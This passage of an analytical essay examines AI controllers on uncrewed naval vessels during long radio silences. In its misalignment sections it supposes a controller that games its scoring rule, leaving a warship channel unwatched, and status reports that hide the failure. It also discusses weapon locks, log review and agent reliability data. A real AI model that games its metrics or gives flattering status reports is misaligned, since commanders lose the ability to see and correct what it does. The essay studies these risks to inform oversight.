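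A munition with 20 minutes of fuel faces the same difficulty and probably has less time to solve it. Thirteen says his boats can overcome Russian jamming but won't explain how. If that is true, Ukraine has been able to keep pilots in charge by improving its communication links, and the pressure to let boats decide alone is weaker than it looks. If he is exaggerating, some boats may already be finishing their attacks alone, and the lack of video would help conceal it.

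### From the Black Sea to the Pacific

Admiral Daryl Caudle warned in October 2026 about repeating Ukraine's success across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, Shephard reported from a symposium in Venice. He was talking about uncrewed systems on land, but the distance is also a problem for boats. At 22 knots, the crossing would take nine and a half days, and a Magura V5 would have to refuel 11 times. The US Navy would therefore need much larger vessels, or a ship to carry small ones most of the way, as the SBU says it did off Libya.

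Distance alone doesn't break a satellite link. With working satellites, an operator in California could watch a vessel near Taiwan much as one in Ukraine watches a boat near Novorossiysk. Staying in touch may even be easier in the middle of the Pacific, far from coastal jammers like Russia's. An American group might repeat the Black Sea pattern on a larger scale, with operators watching the vessels during a long crossing before a short, heavily jammed approach.

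But information about targets would go out of date on the way. After five hours, a ship making 20 knots could be anywhere within 100 nautical miles of its last known position. This was often manageable for Group 13 because Russian ships had few ports to use, and by late 2025 they seldom went more than 25 miles out. After nine and a half days, the original report would be nearly useless. The vessels would need either updates, which they could receive without transmitting, or software that could search for targets by itself. If the updates failed, a longer journey would add to what a controller may have to decide.

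China would also probably attack American communications more effectively than Russia has attacked Ukraine's. In a Pacific war, it could attack satellites and relay aircraft as well as jam signals around harbours. The vessels might then lose their communications link days before they arrived.

The Black Sea is also a poor guide because the boats used there were much cheaper than the Navy's new medium vessels. A Magura V5 sells for about $250,000, so Group 13 could accept damage to three of its eight boats in the attack on the Kotov. Its boats could also keep transmitting because they were small, hard to see and fairly cheap to replace. The Navy's vessels cost an average of $40 million each, as much as 160 Maguras. A commander with only a few of them has a much stronger reason to order radio silence, which could leave a group unwatched for days even if an enemy never managed to jam it.

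## What long unmonitored time would mean if the controller were misaligned

A commander who orders five days of radio silence has to trust the group controller to pursue the aims in its orders. A misaligned controller's behaviour serves some other aim. This differs from an equipment fault, such as software mistaking a ferry for a frigate. A misaligned controller could tell the two ships apart and still send the vessels somewhere the commander wouldn't want them.

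The misalignment could have an ordinary cause. Suppose four vessels are watching a strait, and the developers scored the controller on how many ships it identifies. There are 20 ships a day to identify at the fishing ground, and one a day in the deep channel that warships use. The controller scores best by sending all four vessels to the fishing ground, so over five days without contact, about five ships go through the channel unseen. An operator with a live chart would probably notice within an hour that no vessel was watching the channel.

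This sort of misalignment can occur without advanced AI, but worse cases require it, because the controller would need to have picked up an aim that nobody chose and be able to plan towards it for days.

### What directs the vessels now

As far as is publicly known, the software on American vessels is mostly narrow. It follows routes, avoids traffic and divides up tasks. Sea Hunter and Seahawk both run the Leidos Autonomous Vessel Architecture (LAVA), according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seeks Foreign Customers for LAVA Autonomy Platform Featured on MUSV Ships* (2026). The U.S. Navy reports that its small prototype boats have basic navigation software and some cooperative behaviours for groups, and can run other companies' programs.

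Havoc's software for controlling groups of boats is one existing example. The company's chief executive, Paul Lwin, told Burgess (2026), in *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*, that six of its boats escorted an Army ship in the Pacific and responded to an approaching vessel by themselves. Software can send a boat to meet an intruder without any general understanding of war. Defense Daily's *Leidos Partners With Havoc To Enhance Autonomous Capabilities On USVs* (2026) reports that Leidos planned to test Havoc's software on one of its own vessels with the Navy in the last quarter of 2026. NextGen Defense reports that the two companies want vessels and aircraft to act as a team even when communications fail.

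General-purpose AI models, which can write, reason and plan on almost any subject, are closer to being used for planning missions than for controlling the vessels directly. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare offered $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which would turn a commander's voice or text into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). In theory, one service member without special training could direct a group of vehicles this way (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX and the AI company xAI entered the contest, which covers drones in the air and at sea, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026).

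The orchestrator was still a software development programme on 19 November, according to the Pentagon announcement summarized in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Public evidence of a general-purpose model directing a deployed group of naval vessels is hard to find. An orchestrator might also only translate the order at the pier and leave the rest of the voyage to ordinary navigation software.

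Researchers have gone further, mostly in simulation. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 turns plain instructions into a plan for a simulated vessel and revises it as conditions change. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) applies a similar idea to a mixed team of aerial drones and boats. But Buchholz and colleagues point out in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) that language models lack a model of physics, so they can't determine how long a command should run or whether it will make the vessel drift into an obstacle. Their system therefore uses the language model to choose the action and a separate physics model to choose its duration.

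Armed versions are still a projection. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a fictional scene in which an uncrewed vehicle attacks a target before the watch officer hears about it. The article acknowledges that this may sound like fan fiction but says such an engagement "may be coming soon".

### How silence could make a wrong aim worse

If a controller starts pursuing the wrong aim at a random moment during five days without contact, an average of 60 hours will pass before contact resumes. A vessel travelling at 12 knots covers 720 nautical miles in that time.

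Even after contact resumes, people may not notice a problem. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a common pattern among companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Completion rates and response times look normal while the quality of the work gradually declines, and much damage has built up by the time a person notices. The naval equivalent might be a status report that lists four healthy vessels and 100 identified ships, even though none of the vessels had been near the deep channel.

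A flaw in shared software can affect every vessel in the group. Suppose each of four vessels has a 1 percent chance of carrying a misaligned controller. If those chances were independent, all four would be misaligned in about one group in 100 million, but if the vessels run identical software, this would happen in about one group in 100. The average number of misaligned vessels is the same in both cases, but when identical software is misaligned, the group has no sound vessel whose behaviour could be compared with the others'.

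Some maritime software is already widespread. L3Harris' *ASVIEW™* (2021) put the same software elements on more than 125 vessels, and Leidos is now trying to sell LAVA to foreign navies. The Navy split its order for 30 medium vessels among three builders, which may limit the spread of any one flaw, but a single group controller for all 30 would undo much of that protection. However, shared code also means one correction can repair the whole fleet if somebody finds the flaw.

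Weapons increase the potential harm most. If the commander unlocked them before communication stopped, people ashore might learn of a wrong attack from the target's distress call.

War would also push commanders towards longer silences. Extending a silence from five days to ten doubles the average delay before anyone can discover a wrong aim, from 60 hours to 120. A government in a hurry may also accept fewer limits on the software. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic demanded guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, and the Pentagon rejected its restrictions, according to The Decoder. A navy that wanted to use a general-purpose model as a group controller would face the same question, although that dispute wasn't about boats.

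Few people have published arguments about misaligned naval controllers, so much of the argument here draws on writing about AI agents on land. *Agent Drift* (2026), which comes fairly close to the naval case, argues that the central question is whether AI systems stay aligned with human intent over months and years of continuous operation, not just minutes or hours.

### Why a boat gives software little power

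A misaligned controller could do serious harm with a vessel without gaining much power. It could change course and speed, point the sensors, send messages, run the machinery and, if the weapons are unlocked, fire them, but it couldn't buy fuel, reload a launcher or build another boat.

Fuel and ammunition would strictly limit what a misaligned controller could do. A medium vessel that only just meets the Navy's range requirement can run at 25 knots for 100 hours before it runs out of fuel and drifts until someone recovers it. Refuelling at sea requires a crewed ship, whose sailors would presumably ask why the vessel wasn't where it should be. If each of four vessels carried four missiles, a number chosen for illustration, the group could make at most 16 attacks. That would be a disaster, especially if it started a war, but the commander would know the maximum before the group sailed.

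People can also see a ship, unlike a program running in a data centre. Satellites, aircraft or passing crews may spot a 180-foot vessel in the wrong place, though this helps much more near a coast than in mid-ocean. After 60 hours at 12 knots, a vessel could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.6 million square nautical miles, and a navy that ordered radio silence was already trying to make it hard to find.

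The most important limit is that a person must authorize any use of weapons, but its strength depends on how the weapon is built. The controller's aims matter much less if a person has to release a lock that the controller can't operate. If the lock is part of the controller's own software, the commander is relying on the same program that may be misaligned. The GARC accident in Channel Islands Harbor is a reason to prefer a physical lock, because a single mistaken message was enough to release the boat's autonomy mode.

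John Babick similarly argues in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* that by 2027 a destroyer's executive officer should expect AI aboard to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient". He is writing about crewed ships, but being bounded matters even more on a vessel with nobody aboard. If the controller can only choose between search patterns inside a fixed zone, a wrong aim will cause little beyond a bad search.

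Over the next few years, an uncrewed vessel is more likely to attack the wrong ship because it misread a camera image than because its controller was misaligned. According to Ocean News' *Fully Autonomous Surface Vessels*, all companies that operate uncrewed vessels share a substantial weakness in perception, meaning the software's ability to work out what is around it. The people aboard the target couldn't tell which fault caused the attack, but engineers would need to, because a better camera wouldn't fix a misaligned controller.

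### AI that helps write the orders

A misaligned system that advised commanders could affect far more vessels than a misaligned group controller, and it wouldn't need a break in communications to do so. Suppose the Navy used an orchestrator to plan missions for all of the roughly 70 medium vessels it hopes to buy. A slight bias in how the software chose routes or ranked targets would affect every mission before the vessels left the pier. A group controller at sea directs only its own few vessels, and only until their fuel runs out, while the orchestrator would plan new missions every day.

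Having a human approve each plan, the usual proposal, is a real safeguard if that person has time and some independent information. But checking 70 plans at ten minutes each takes almost 12 hours, and staff in a war would be tempted to skim. Babick wants sailors to trust shipboard AI enough to use it, but "not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". That balance will be harder to keep if the software is usually right.

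A flawed order goes uncorrected for longer once the group stops reporting, unless commanders ashore discover the flaw and broadcast a correction.

### Do AI systems stay reliable over long runs?

The best numbers come from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which analysed 10,664 runs by nine language models on four kinds of artificial task. In the task most like real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain of locations and could learn the next one only by inspecting the current one. The table gives success rates for six of the models.

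| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

The pattern isn't perfectly tidy, since the last model did better at 16 steps than at four, but no model succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. Mittal explains the decline with a simple formula. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and every step has to succeed, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability

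*r*ᴴ

A controller that is 99 percent reliable on each step would complete a task of 16 dependent steps 85 percent of the time and one of 100 steps 37 percent of the time. It would need to be about 99.8 percent reliable on each step to complete 60 steps 90 percent of the time.

Mittal's own projections are less convincing. They put success at 42 percent for eight steps and 24 percent for 100, but they start from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, which would give about 2 percent for eight steps and practically zero for 100.

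Mittal also found that on long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, and that a model rarely recovered after one error. The decline was steeper when the models could see less of their own history, a limit a designer might set to save computing power on a small boat.

These models are well behind today's best, and the tasks are unlike a patrol. Many decisions at sea don't depend on each other, so misjudging a trawler needn't affect later decisions, although losing track of the vessel's own position could. The number of decisions also depends on conditions, not just on hours at sea. At an invented rate of one unforeseen event every two days, a controller would face only two or three in five days, whereas in a crowded strait it might face 16 choices within a few hours.

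Poor reliability is also a different problem from misalignment, and it partly limits what a misaligned controller can do. A controller that loses its way after 16 steps can't complete a five-day patrol for its commander, but it would also struggle to complete a five-day plan of its own. A controller that reliably carries out long plans but has the wrong aim is more worrying. Better models will make patrols safer by making controllers more reliable, but they will also make this kind of misaligned controller more plausible.

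*Agent Drift* projects more dramatic effects as agents' behaviour degrades over long use, with a 42 percent fall in task success and 3.2 times as many human interventions. Both figures come from a simulation, not measurements of working agents, so they are weak evidence about what a vessel would do in its second week.

### Why 27 hours can't be set against five days

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete, called the time horizon. Its latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. This does not show that AI could run the group for the first day or so of a five-day (120-hour) silence.

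But the 27 hours measure difficulty. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not how long an agent can act alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon.

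Converting the patrol into human working time doesn't make the comparison valid. Suppose the controller makes 60 decisions in five days and an officer would need five minutes for each. The total is five hours of work, which is well below 27 hours, but the total is the wrong figure to compare. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the patrol would mostly be a five-minute task done 60 times. It becomes a long task only to the extent that later decisions build on earlier ones.

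A 50 percent success rate would also be useless for deciding what to attack. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that estimating horizons at 99 percent reliability would require much larger and better sets of tasks, with about 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths. He also reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. If that ratio still held and applied to cameras at sea, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes.

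Even in software, the difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking about two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Time horizons also differ for office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80 percent success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured in its own internal work.

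METR's November update also tested judgement, which is closer to what a controller needs when it finds a sinking yacht. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. A time horizon of any length measures capability and doesn't show which aims the model would pursue while nobody was watching.

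### What the logs can show afterwards

When the vessels return, engineers can read the logs. A good log would show where each vessel went, what its sensors recorded, which options the controller considered and whether it stayed inside its zones. Engineers can check much of this against other evidence. For example, a vessel that logged five days at 6 knots should have more fuel left than if it had travelled at 12, and each vessel's radar may have recorded where the others were. The log is more reliable if a separate recorder keeps it, because the record then doesn't depend only on the controller.

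The amount of material is a practical problem. Four vessels with one camera each would bring back 480 hours of video from five silent days, which would take one person 60 eight-hour working days to watch. Software could pick out the interesting parts, but the reviewers would then also depend on its selection.

Logs are much weaker evidence of why a controller did something than of what it did. In the strait example, they would show four vessels in the fishing ground. Engineers would still have to work out whether the cause was the scoring rule, a bad sensor or a reasonable guess that a scout was hiding among the trawlers. With narrow software, they can often rerun the program with the same inputs and trace the rule responsible. A general-purpose model learns much of its behaviour in training, so there may be no single rule responsible, and its written explanation may not match what caused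 the choice.

A clean log from one patrol doesn't prove much. If officers review 60 independent decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident only that the controller errs less than about 5 percent of the time. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 clean decisions, or 50 patrols of 60 decisions each. The calculation also assumes that future patrols will resemble the reviewed ones, so 50 patrols with the weapons locked would be poor evidence of what the controller would do with them unlocked.

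Reviews are still useful for mistakes that a navy can fix. Engineers could correct the scoring rule before the next patrol and send the change to every vessel with the same software, and the navy would have lost five days of watching one channel. But if a vessel sinks the wrong ship on the second day of the silence, nobody will see the log for at least three more days. It might then help establish who was responsible and, if the two countries weren't already fighting, perhaps persuade the other government that nobody had ordered the attack.
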